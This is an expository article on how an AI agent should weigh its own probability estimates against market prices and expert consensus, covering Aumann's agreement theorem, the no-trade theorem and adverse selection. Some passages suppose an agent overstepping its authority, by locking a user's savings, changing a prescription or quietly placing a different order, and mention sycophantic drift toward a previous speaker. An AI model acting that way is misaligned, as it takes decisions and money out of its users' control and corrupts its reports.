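# When an AI Agent Should Act on Beliefs That Diverge from Consensus

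## What it means for an AI agent to disagree with a consensus

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as searching the web, writing to people or placing orders. Some of the estimates it forms along the way differ from a consensus, which is an aggregate of many people's or systems' judgments, such as a market price, a crowd forecast or the settled view of experts. The agent then has to decide what to believe and what to do. Philosophers and economists studied the same problem in humans long before AI agents existed, mostly under the name of epistemic deference. EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* defines this as updating one's beliefs on what others appear to believe, even without knowing their reasons or finding them persuasive.

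Suppose a contract pays $1 if a certain event happens and nothing if it does not, and it trades at 55 cents. An AI agent researches the event and puts the chance at 70%. It could buy the contract, tell its user that the market looks wrong, or conclude that its own research probably missed something.

### Where the two numbers come from

A price of 55 cents can be read as a probability because traders buy or sell depending on how likely they think the event is. If a trader thinks the event has a chance p, the contract is worth p dollars to her on average, since it pays $1 if the event happens. She expects to gain by buying at 55 cents if p is above 0.55, and by selling if p is below it. Buyers push the price up and sellers push it down, so it settles roughly where the money on the two sides balances. Journalists already treat such prices as percentages. Fortune gave the mid-September 2025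 prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large prediction markets, as a 6% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of that year and a 14% chance of two interest-rate cuts by the US Federal Reserve. These percentages are approximate, since fees, thin trading and other distortions can move a price away from any sensible probability.

The agent reached its 70% differently. It started from a prior, the probability it held before looking at the particulars. This might be 40%, because similar events happened in 40% of past cases. Then it found evidence, perhaps a regulatory filing that is 3.5 times as likely to appear when such an event is coming as when it is not. The agent updated, meaning it revised its prior in light of the evidence, by using Bayes' rule to multiply the prior odds by that ratio. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 7 to 3, or 70%.

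The result is only as accurate as its inputs. If the filing is only twice as likely when the event is coming as when it isn't, the odds are 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%, and nearly all of the disagreement with the market disappears. The traders may also have read the filing, in which case the market price may already reflect it.

### Independent and final estimates

The 70% is the agent's independent estimate: the probability it reaches from its own evidence, before taking account of what others believe. It may draw on facts that other people publish and on arguments they make, but not on the bare fact that they hold a certain view. The final estimate takes in that fact as well. An agent that learns of the 55-cent price and moves from 70% to, say, 60% has an independent estimate of 70% and a final estimate of 60%. (How far it ought to move is a hard question, and the 60% here is only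 an illustration.)

EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the concept to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that no accepted term existed for a person's opinion before that person factored in everyone else's. Hal Finney then invited readers to name it. A year later, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk proposed that people explicitly separate their opinions before and after this adjustment, and the economist Robin Hanson questioned where the line falls. He asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia was his impression, which should rest only on evidence he has verified himself, or his belief, which also takes in other people's impressions. This problem is greater for a language model, which learned nearly everything it knows from text that other people wrote, much of it already shaped by some consensus. An agent that comes across the 55-cent price in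 a news story halfway through its research no longer has an independent estimate. Recording its own estimate before looking at the market helps, but cannot remove what the model absorbed in training.

Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, shows why the two numbers need separate labels. Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees. After sharing all their arguments about one tree, Adam gives a 0.8 chance that it is an oak and Beatrice gives 0.4. An outsider who knew only this would say 0.6, and Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should too. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 and announces it, while Adam stays at 0.8. Charlie's own estimate is 0.4. The average of the three independent estimates is (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53. But if Charlie averages his estimate with the two he hears, he gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3, which is 0.6. This counts Adam's opinion one and a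 half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes half of it. Lewis's remedy is for Adam to report both figures, 0.8 "by my lights" and 0.6 all things considered.

The damage grows with the size of the group. In the comments under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, one reader described unpublished simulations of a crowd guessing a cow's weight. Members guessed in turn, each averaging a fresh observation with the crowd's running mean. The more weight they gave to the mean, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it gives an agent a reason to publish its 70% even when it does not fully believe it. If the agent published only "60%", the next forecaster could not tell how much of that number came from the market.

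### Scoring the disagreement

The Brier score is the usual way to compare the two forecasts once the outcome is known. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
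|---|---|---|
| Market, 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| Agent, 70% | 0.0900 | 0.4900 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time, which is a useful baseline. A forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she actually believes.

The agent beats the market by 0.1125 if the event happens and trails it by 0.1875 if it does not. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain because the agent's forecast is more extreme than the market's. Over many contracts like this one, the agent's 70% would be the better forecast only if the events happened more than 62.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two estimates.

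The outcome of one contract is very weak evidence about whether the agent or the market had the better estimate. If the market's estimate of 55% is exactly correct, an agent that estimated 70% will still get the better score 55% of the time, because the event happens that often. Measuring an agent's edge, the amount by which its estimates are more accurate than the consensus, therefore takes many questions.

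### Reporting, reversible action and irreversible action

One option for an agent that disagrees with a market price is to report the disagreement: "My research gives 70%, the market is at 55%, and my final estimate is 60%." This has almost no downside and leaves the decision with a person, who may know why the market is at that price.

The agent can also take a small, reversible action. Ten contracts cost $5.50, and the agent can sell them tomorrow. The sale never exactly undoes the purchase, because it goes through at tomorrow's price and after fees, but the user cannot lose more than $5.50. Setting an alert or paying for one more data source also counts.

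The agent can also take an action that nobody can undo. It might lock the user's savings in the contract until the event resolves, wire money to an outside account, or publish an accusation under the user's name based on a 70% estimate.

All of these can follow from the same belief. At a final estimate of 60%, each contract bought at 55 cents returns an average profit of 5 cents. That may justify spending $5.50, but not the savings, which would be lost in four cases out of ten. The right size for a stake has to be calculated separately.

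An agent needs more than a good final estimate to decide whether to act. In principle, once the estimate is right, the agent has little left to do except choose the action with the highest expected value. But expected value also depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could repair it, and the probability includes neither. The final estimate can also be wrong, and the agent may have no authority to spend the money, however good its estimate is.

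An agent can also act on a view it doesn't believe. Lewis, answering his critics in the comments, allows that it can be worth acting as if a dissenting view were right, by researching it further, while continuing to believe the experts. His essay quotes the macroeconomist Scott Sumner, who argues in print for his own estimate because he thinks the profession learns only when economists reach conclusions independently of the standard model. But if given a dictator's powers, Sumner says, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own."

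### Agents that already trade

On September 23, 2026, Public, a New York investing app, announced AI agents that let ordinary customers trade event contracts like the one in the example, or use the contracts' prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, describes how it works. Kalshi handles the trades and supplies the contracts, which cover matters such as Federal Reserve decisions, regulatory approvals and companies' quarterly shipments. The customer explains a strategy in plain English, and the agent turns it into fixed rules and shows them as a visual plan. Nothing runs until the customer approves the plan, and after that the agent cannot trade outside its conditions. Public had earlier described its agents in a similar way, saying that they do only what the customer tells them (FX News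 Group, *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*).

Under that design, the disagreement with the market belongs to the customer. If she approves the rule "buy whenever this trades below 60 cents", she is betting that the event has at least a 60% chance of happening, even if she hasn't thought of it that way. The agent can contribute its own estimate only while the two are drafting the plan.

Six days later, Robinhood, a much larger brokerage, left more room for the software's judgment. Its agents run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and they can research the market, build strategies and place trades. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week, but the company itself said only that eligible US customers would get the agents "soon". These agents serve as a contrast,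 not a second example of event trading, because The Information had mentioned event contracts only as something Robinhood might add later.

By default, the customer must approve each trade manually, but can switch this requirement off at any time (Robinhood, 2026). An agent that disagrees with a price can only report its view and propose a trade while approval is on, but once it is off, the agent can place an order that no person has read. The agent can reach only the money in a dedicated account, and customers can cap how much it trades at a time, which limits the damage. The customer remains responsible, according to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a help page for people who connect their own agents, although Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong.

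### Disagreement without a price

Most consensus views have no market price from which to read a probability. Suppose a panel of specialists recommends drug A as the first treatment for some condition, and a hospital's AI agent, having read several newer trials, puts a 70% chance on drug B working better for patients over eighty. The panel published no probability, so the agent has to guess how confident the specialists are. Their recommendation also reflects side effects and cost, so a doctor could accept the 70% and still sensibly prescribe drug A. There is also no set date when the question will be resolved and the agent's estimate can be given a Brier score.

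The agent still has the usual options. It can tell the doctor about the trials, ask a pharmacist to review the case, or change the prescription itself and perhaps harm a patient before anyone notices. Telling the doctor also helps test the agent's belief. Lewis points out that most people who believe they have evidence the experts overlooked are mistaken, often because the experts already know of it and think it weak, and that the natural test is to show the experts the evidence and see whether they change their minds.

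Sometimes the user is the one who disagrees with the consensus. Lewis imagines a mother who plans to start day trading tomorrow by shorting Google, betting that its share price will fall. Her child might point out that hedge funds with better data will be on the other side of the trade. An AI agent in the child's place would have the consensus behind it and would very likely be right. That gives the agent good reason to speak up, but because the money is the mother's, it has no obvious grounds to block the order or quietly place a different one.

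People have one of two intuitions about such cases. The first is that the crowd usually knows more. Lewis holds a strong version of this view, on which a person should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally good judge, and almost none against real experts. On this view, the agent should treat its 70% estimate as one opinion among those of everyone with money in the market. The second intuition is that a capable reasoner should follow its own reasoning. Claire Zabel, replying to Lewis, thought that so few experts correct for common biases that a less informed person who does can often beat them in certain cases. Lewis associated the bolder form of this view with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and reduced it to two claims, that experts do badly on a fair number of questions and that a good reasoner can reliably tell which questions those are. An agent that buys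 at 55 cents because of its own 70% estimate is relying on both claims. Lewis judged the record of Yudkowsky and his circle to be poor, while another commenter called it really strong, and Lewis granted that single cases settle little either way.

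## Why disagreement is itself evidence: the agreement theorem

An agent that gives an event a 70% chance and then sees it trading at 55 cents has new evidence. Other people, some of whom have probably studied the same event, think it less likely, and they may know something the agent does not. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start from the same prior cannot hold different probabilities for an event once those probabilities are common knowledge between them, even if they have seen entirely different evidence and never tell each other what it was.

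### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions. The two people have a common prior, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. Both update by Bayes' rule. Their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Aumann represents what a person knows by grouping together the states of the world that she cannot tell apart. These groups, called cells, do not overlap, and together they cover every possible state. A second person with different information divides the same states into different cells. A fact is common knowledge when it holds throughout a region that contains the true state and consists of whole cells from each person's division. Neither person then considers any state outside that region possible, or thinks that the other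 might.

Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice assigns the event probability q₁ and Bob assigns it q₂. Alice then assigns it q₁ in each of her cells in the region. The event's probability in the whole region is the average of her probabilities across those cells, weighted by how likely each cell is, so it is also q₁. The same calculation over Bob's cells gives q₂. But the event has only one probability in the region, so q₁ = q₂.

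### Nine states and four announcements

A small example shows how people reach this point by talking. Nine states, numbered 1 to 9, are equally likely, and the event is that the true state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1, so the event will not happen, but nobody knows this. Alice knows only which of the groups {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9} contains the true state. Bob knows only which of {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9} contains it.

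Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of those three states belongs to the event, so she assigns the event a probability of 1/3. Bob has four possible states left, two of them in the event, so his probability is 1/2. They take turns announcing their current probabilities. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives this rule for conversations in general.

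| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States ruled out | States still publicly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 0, in states 7, 8 and 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 0, in states 5 and 6 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 1, in state 4 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | nothing different | none | 1 to 3 |

The third line, where Alice repeats 1/3, is the least obvious. It changes Bob's mind because it rules out state 4. If the true state were 4, Alice would have started with {4,5,6}, and Bob's announcement of 1/2 would have eliminated 5 and 6. She would then have been certain of the event and announced 1. Bob moves from 1/2 to 1/3 while Alice stays at 1/3, so they do not split the difference.

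The example also shows why the theorem requires common knowledge. Before anyone speaks, Alice and Bob know each other's numbers but still disagree. Alice can work out that Bob's group is {1,2,3,4}, so he is at 1/2. Bob can work out that Alice is at 1/3, because she would be at 1/3 in either of the two groups he considers possible for her. But Bob cannot rule out state 4, where Alice would think he might be at 0, so he does not know that she knows his number. Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues note in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World* that people can know each other's probabilities to any finite order, however high, and still differ.

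No real pair of agents has the infinitely many levels of knowledge that common knowledge requires. However, *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that a weaker, approximate form of common knowledge is enough to rule out substantial disagreement.

### How long agreement takes, and what it leaves out

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two people share a prior and each has finitely many cells. They also showed how to construct, for any number n, a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers for n − 1 steps and agree only at the last one. An observer could therefore watch 99 rounds of a 100-round exchange and mistake both people for stubborn.

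Aaronson showed that two people can come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging at most 1/(δε²) messages. Coming within 10 percentage points with 90% probability takes at most 1,000 messages, and coming within 25 points with 75% probability takes at most 64. The bound does not depend on how much they know.

The proof tracks the average square of their estimates over all possible states. Information pushes estimates toward 0 and 1, which raises this average. As long as the two estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can never exceed 1, so this can continue for at most 1/(δε²) messages. Aaronson expected to find that honest people disagree because full agreement would take too long, but this result changed his mind. However, his method for imitating perfect Bayesians takes a number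 of computational steps exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), or exponential in one billion for the 10-point example.

He also draws out a consequence that an agent can use to check quickly whether a conversation resembles the kind the theorem describes. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice must expect Bob's next number to be 90% on average, because he will take her 90% as a summary of her evidence and add his own. Most people would instead guess 10% or 15%. If an AI agent reports 70% to its user and can predict that the user will still be below 70% afterward, they are not in the situation Aumann described, because at least one of them is discounting the other.

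People can also agree without learning all they could from each other. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each hold one random bit, a 0 or a 1, and the event happens if the bits differ. Both say the probability is 1/2, so they agree at once, and exchanging more probabilities won't help. If they showed each other their bits, they would know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such failures are rare in a mathematical sense. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with dice. If two people each roll a fair die and ask whether the results match, both are stuck at 1/6. But if each face has a slightly different chance, the probability a person announces reveals which number she rolled. These differences are fractions of a percentage point, so a real person or a language model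 that rounds its estimates would miss them.

The same review describes a case in which agreement should make both sides more confident. A coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of two flips, without knowing whether they saw the same one. Both see heads, so each is 90% confident that the coin favors heads. Once Abigail shares her estimate, Benjamin moves to about 94%, because she may have seen a different flip. If they then compared notes, they would end at 90% if they saw the same flip and roughly 99% if they saw different ones. An agent that agrees with another forecaster therefore gains more from asking what the forecaster read than from hearing the number again.

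### Where a prior comes from

In the example, Alice and Bob had a common prior by assumption. Aumann took this assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who held that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann admitted that his theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree heartily. He thought the evidence inconclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

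In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that tastes are personal but not that probabilities are, when the standard theory derives both separately for each individual. Robin Hanson replies in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that tastes and probabilities mean different things. A person who calls a flood unlikely is making a claim about floods, which she does not do by caring little about them, so her freedom to choose her tastes does not extend to her probabilities.

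Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, went further and asked how people come to have their priors. Something caused each prior, such as genes or upbringing, and a person can hold beliefs about that cause. Suppose Alice and Bob both believe that the process that produced their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's. Hanson (2001), in *Why Common Priors*, stated that their priors must then be the same. To keep a different prior, Alice has to believe that the process behind hers tracked the truth better than the process behind Bob's.

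This applies especially to a language model, because its developers know some of the causes of its prior. Training usually starts from random numbers. If an agent gives a claim 70% but would have given it 60% with different starting numbers, it has no reason to think the numbers it got made it more accurate. It could still defend its prior by citing better training data or a good forecasting record, which others can check.

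Aaronson finds this argument appealing but rejects its conclusion. If two people's priors differ because of their schooling, then they had the same prior before school, and the same reasoning extends back to genes and beyond. But he thinks that five-year-olds at Sunday school acquire a prior there rather than update one they share with every other child. Alice can calculate what she would believe with Bob's prior without being able to adopt that prior. He does not conclude that all priors are equally good, and *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* likewise argues against the claim that anything can happen once theorists drop the common prior.

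An agent rarely needs to settle this dispute. A central bank's past decisions limit what anyone can sensibly believe about its next one before looking at the details, far more than any similar record limits priors about religion. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) also derives an agreement theorem from a more local condition, that two agents with the same information hold the same probabilities. The theorem still requires each agent to reason consistently and to be certain of its own beliefs.

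In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (quoted in Econlib, 2015), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They suspect that typical disagreements are dishonest, because each side relies on a prior that it reasons better than other people, and objects when other people do the same. Aaronson cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves above their average colleague. The charge of dishonesty seems too strong for people who have never checked whether they reason better than others. Still, an agent about to set a consensus aside could ask whether it would accept the same justification from a forecaster who disagreed with it.

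### When two runs of one model differ

Language models seem to fit the theorem better than people do, but Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that the fit is superficial. Two copies of one model have identical weights (the numbers set during training), which is about as close to a common prior as two agents could get. In many systems, each agent can also read everything the others write. But Konigsberg notes that different models have different weights even when they learned from the same text, and that one model can contradict itself when a user rephrases the question. Konigsberg's main objection is that a model has no beliefs to report. It assigns probabilities to strings of words, and may write "the probability of rain tomorrow is 70%" because that is a likely sentence, without having assigned rain a probability of 0.7.

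On this view, two people genuinely disagree when they have different evidence, so each can infer from the disagreement that the other has seen something they haven't. Two models only "pseudo-disagree", because their outputs differ as a result of different training or partly random word choice, neither of which is evidence about the question they were asked, such as whether it will rain.

The argument is strongest for two runs of one model. Suppose the agent that gave 70% runs again on the same documents and returns 62%. Nothing about the event changed between the runs, so the second run is not independent evidence, and the user should not treat a third run at 70% as a majority for that figure. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) similarly argues that a model's repeated answers come from closely related distributions, so they may agree because of how the model works rather than how the world is.

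Konigsberg grants that a wide spread between runs can still mark a question as hard or badly posed, and an agent whose runs range from 50% to 80% has little basis for betting against a price of 55 cents. But the spread is unreliable even as a measure of the model's own uncertainty. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers at a time from two models and used the frequencies as probabilities. With GPT-4.1-mini, this worked better than asking the model to state its probabilities, but with GPT-5.4-nano, whose repeated answers were often far too uniform, it worked about as well.

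The premise also holds less well for agents with web access. If the second run opened a court document that the first run never found, part of the gap between 70% and 62% comes from a difference in evidence. Comparing what the two runs read would then be more useful than averaging their estimates.

Konigsberg goes too far in treating disagreement between different models as information only about the models. A thermometer has no beliefs, as Konigsberg points out, but its reading is still evidence of the temperature. A number is evidence if its source has tended to be right, whatever that source is. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams answered questions with help from two AI agents. In about 375 cases, people revised an answer when the two AIs agreed, and every final answer was correct. Perfect accuracy will not carry over to harder questions, but this result is hard to reconcile with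 the claim that agreement between models is uninformative. When the AIs disagreed, people who went with the one that expressed more confidence were right only 54.5% of the time, though there were only about eleven such cases.

### Agreement between people and AI systems

Recent agreement protocols rely on this kind of track record instead of a common prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a predictive model taking turns stating a probability for each patient. The model has learned from far more patients, while the doctor can observe things such as a patient's reaction to touch. Both must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, across all the occasions on which the doctor said 40% and the model then answered 70%, the outcome must occur 70% of the time. The doctor's answers to the model must pass the same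 test.

When both sides pass, their predictions come within ε of each other after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds on all but a fraction δ of occasions, which matches Aaronson's bound. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either side's first ones. Neither side needs a prior, and the result does not depend on whether the model has beliefs. If the doctor and the model each give only their top choice of treatment, without numbers, a related condition produces approximate agreement within 1/(εδ) rounds.

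That helps because most agreement protocols assume that people hold probabilistic beliefs and can communicate them, which *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) identifies as a weakness. But naming only an action can lose information. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when agents exchange only their best actions, reaching agreement can take arbitrarily many bits, even in problems that a better protocol would solve with little communication.

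Agreement alone does not guarantee that the two sides have pooled what they know. Collina and colleagues (2025) add a condition under which it does. Whenever the combined information would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one side's information must be enough on its own to predict slightly better than that guess. The two random bits violate this condition because neither improves the prediction without the other. A scan and a doctor's impression will often satisfy it because each usually provides some information about the illness on its own.

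Shi and colleagues tested how close current language models come to these conditions. Two agents each saw half the cells of a six-by-six maze and exchanged messages about the next move. For three of the four models, stating probabilities helped no more than naming a move. They then trained a small network on past exchanges to correct each stated probability in light of the previous message. After four rounds, the corrected messages at least doubled the average share of mazes solved, compared with uncorrected probabilities. Some of this gain came from a simple pattern, since the right move was almost always down or right. Overriding choices of up or left worked about as well as the correction for GPT-5.4-nano, and slightly less well for GPT-5. When two of the models passed on their full responses instead, they solved almost no mazes.

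In a separate test on small purpose-trained models, Shi and colleagues added overconfidence and sycophancy, which here means drifting toward the previous speaker's number. The agents then did worse the longer they talked. When a user says 40%, an agent might move from 70% to 50% because of what she might know, which is roughly what Aumann's agents do. But if it moves because it learned in training to please people, the resulting agreement has no value as evidence. An observer can tell the two cases apart only from a record of many such exchanges and their outcomes, which is also why the protocols suit a clinic better than a one-off political question.

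### Facing a price

The traders who set a market price of 55 cents never learn that the agent's estimate is 70%. Because the two numbers do not become common knowledge, the theorem does not require them to match, and continuing to disagree with the market does not show that the agent is irrational. The price is also a balance of many traders' orders, not one person's probability.

The agent can still reason as Bob did and ask what the traders might have seen that would lead them to 55 cents. It cannot put the question to them, as a hospital's agent could put it to a doctor, and this leaves it without a crucial fact. Aumann illustrates the problem with a coin about which two people know nothing at first, so that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that has seen three heads and one tail says 4/6, or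 about 67%. Someone else, who has watched different tosses of the same coin, announces 33%. How far the agent should move depends on how many tosses that person saw:

| Tosses behind the other person's 33% | Heads among them | Agent's estimate after combining both sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 57% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 3 | 44% |
| 100 | 33 | 35% |

The same announcement can justify a move of 10 points or of 32, depending on the evidence behind it. A price is ambiguous in the same way, because 55 cents could reflect one trader's hunch or months of work by several hundred people. If some of the traders read the same filing as the agent, their evidence overlaps with the agent's, so the agent should move less than the table implies.

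The agent cannot compare estimates with the traders in conversation, but it can get some of the same information by watching the price over time. If the filing came out on Monday and the price jumped that afternoon, the traders have probably read it, and the 55-cent price already includes the agent's best evidence. If the price didn't move, they may have missed the filing, expected it, or thought it unimportant. Bob changed his mind when Alice repeated her estimate of 1/3, and an unchanged price can be informative in the same way. The agent can get a more direct response by placing an order, since a trade happens only if someone takes the other side.

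## Why someone willing to take the other side is a warning: the no-trade theorem

An agent that bids 55 cents for a contract it values at 70 needs a seller who prefers the 55 cents, and that seller may have a good reason. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, proved that under certain conditions that possibility is enough to stop the trade. Under those conditions, people who have no reason to trade before they receive private information have none afterward, however far apart their estimates have moved.

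Milgrom and Stokey give the example of a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season. They argue that once he tries to buy, others can infer that he has learned something, and the price moves before he can profit. Earlier economists had argued that he could profit because one trader is too small to move the market, but Milgrom and Stokey reply that a trader with new information is never that small.

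### The theorem and its conditions

The proof assumes that before any private news arrives, the traders have already made every trade that would help one of them without hurting another. Anyone who wanted insurance, for example, has already bought it. No trader prefers risk, and all of them agree on how likely any piece of news is if the event will happen and how likely it is if it won't. When a trade takes place, it is common knowledge that everyone involved accepts it. Under these conditions, nobody can expect to gain from trading on private news, and if everyone strictly dislikes risk, no trade happens.

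Agreeing on how to read evidence is a weaker requirement than sharing a prior. Suppose one trader gives an event a 40% chance and another gives it 60%, and both think a regulatory filing is 3.5 times as likely when the event is coming. They will already have bet on their original difference, and the filing gives them no reason to bet again. But if one thinks the filing is only twice as likely, they may well trade after it comes out, even though both have read it.

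The proof is short for a bet between two people, Alice and Bob, with a common prior. The bet only moves money between them, so their gains add up to zero in every state of the world. Consider the region of states in which it is common knowledge that both accept. If Bob expects to gain in each of his cells there, he gains on average over the whole region, and the same goes for Alice. But their averages must also add up to zero, so they cannot both be positive. *Learning and belief based trade* credits Kreps and Tirole with similar results for risk-neutral traders. Milton Harris named the result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

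Millions of people do trade, so some of the theorem's conditions must often fail. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects to the assumption of rational expectations, which lets every trader work out the equilibrium price and removes the need for a theory of how prices form. Milgrom and Stokey themselves asked how information gets into prices if informed people do not trade, a puzzle that also limits how informative any price can be. An agent can still use the theorem's conditions as a checklist and ask which one fails in the trade it is considering.

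### A bet at 42 cents

Alice and Bob, from the nine-state example, show how a proposed bet fails. The event is state 3 or 4. Alice, whose group is {1,2,3}, gives it a probability of 1/3, and Bob, whose group is {1,2,3,4}, gives it 1/2. Before either has announced anything, someone suggests that Alice sell Bob a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, at a price of 42 cents. Bob values the contract at 50 cents, so he expects to gain 8 cents. Alice values it at about 33 cents, so she expects to gain about 9.

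Each side might first check whether it can learn anything from the other's acceptance. Since each already knows the other's probability, it seems that neither can, so both accept. Milgrom and Stokey call this reasoning first-order sophistication.

The bet collapses when they reason one step further:

1. Bob would buy only if his group is {1,2,3,4}. In his other two groups he knows that the event will not happen.
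2. If Alice's group were {4,5,6}, Bob's willingness to buy would tell her that the state is 4. The event would then be certain, and selling at 42 cents would lose her 58 cents, so she would refuse.
3. If Alice agrees to sell, Bob can therefore rule out state 4. That leaves 1, 2 and 3, and his estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3.
4. A contract worth 33 cents is not worth buying for 42, so Bob withdraws.

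The same steps rule out every price between 33 and 50 cents. Alice never told Bob her probability. He learned enough from her willingness to sell by considering when she would have refused.

Milgrom and Stokey give an example with five possible signals, in which two people each think they have a 2/3 chance of winning an even one-dollar bet. Similar reasoning eliminates one signal after another until only one is left at which both would accept. At that signal the chances are exactly even, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

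### Who is selling, and why

An agent rarely knows enough to carry out this elimination, but it can still allow for adverse selection. This is the tendency for an offer to be accepted mainly by those who know something that makes it bad for whoever made it.

Suppose the agent posts a bid at 55 cents and one randomly chosen trader sees it. An uninformed trader always sells, while an informed trader knows the outcome and sells only if the event will not happen. If a share s of traders are informed, the bid is certain to fill if the event will not happen and fills with probability 1 − s if it will. By Bayes' rule, once the bid fills, an agent that started at 70% should revise its probability to 0.7(1 − s) / [0.7(1 − s) + 0.3].

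| Share of traders who know the outcome | Estimate after the bid fills, starting from 70% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 10% | 67.7% | 57.4% |
| 20% | 65.1% | 54.5% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 47.4% |
| 60% | 48.3% | 37.5% |

If the agent's estimate should have been 70%, it expects a profit as long as fewer than about 48% of traders are informed. If its final estimate is 60%, the expected profit disappears at about 19%. Real traders seldom know the outcome for certain, which weakens the effect, but they can choose which bids to look at, which strengthens it.

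The agent will not know s, but it can ask who is selling and why they would sell if the agent were right. If it can name a plausible reason, it can give the sale less weight as evidence. If the only explanation it can find is that the seller knows more, it should lower its estimate or not buy the contract.

Some contracts fail this test almost automatically. *No trade under verifiable information* (Galanis, 2025) shows that if everyone knows that one trader always knows a security's true value, nobody else should agree to trade with that person, even if their priors differ. A weaker condition has the same effect. For example, it can be enough that an oil expert would know if a well were completely dry, even if she could not otherwise tell how much oil it holds. Contracts on a company's quarterly shipments come close to this because some employees know the figures before other traders do.

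Bets on military events may be another case. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that 52% of long-shot bets on Polymarket's military and defense markets won. Long shots should lose most of the time, so an agent selling them at low prices should suspect that some buyers have inside information.

### Good reasons for the other side to trade

Hedging is the clearest innocent reason for someone to take the other side of an agent's trade, because a hedger need not think the agent is wrong. Suppose a supplier will earn $1,000 if a regulator approves a product and nothing if it does not. She sells the agent 500 contracts that each pay $1 on approval, at 55 cents each, for a total of $275. She then has $775 if the product is approved and $275 if it is not. If the true chance of approval is 56%, the sale costs her $5 on average, which she may gladly pay to avoid ending up with nothing.

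People also sell because they need cash. Someone who bought the contract at 30 cents may need rent money before the event resolves. Milgrom and Stokey exclude both motives by assuming everyone starts with the right holdings. An agent can look for signs of them, such as a large sale on a day without news, although an informed seller would also want her order to look routine.

Other traders are mistaken or bet for fun. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) examined 41.6 million trades on Kalshi. Informed trading moved prices more in markets about a single person or company than in broader markets. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, still earned twice as much per contract there, because their customers bought "yes" too often in markets that mostly resolved "no". According to *Better To Bet On 'No' In Order To Win Money At Kalshi*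 (Edelstein, 2026), traders in these markets bought "yes" about 61% of the time, while "yes" won about 32% of the time. The losses of these buyers helped cover what the market makers lost to informed traders. An agent selling an overpriced "yes" therefore has a believable explanation for why someone would buy it.

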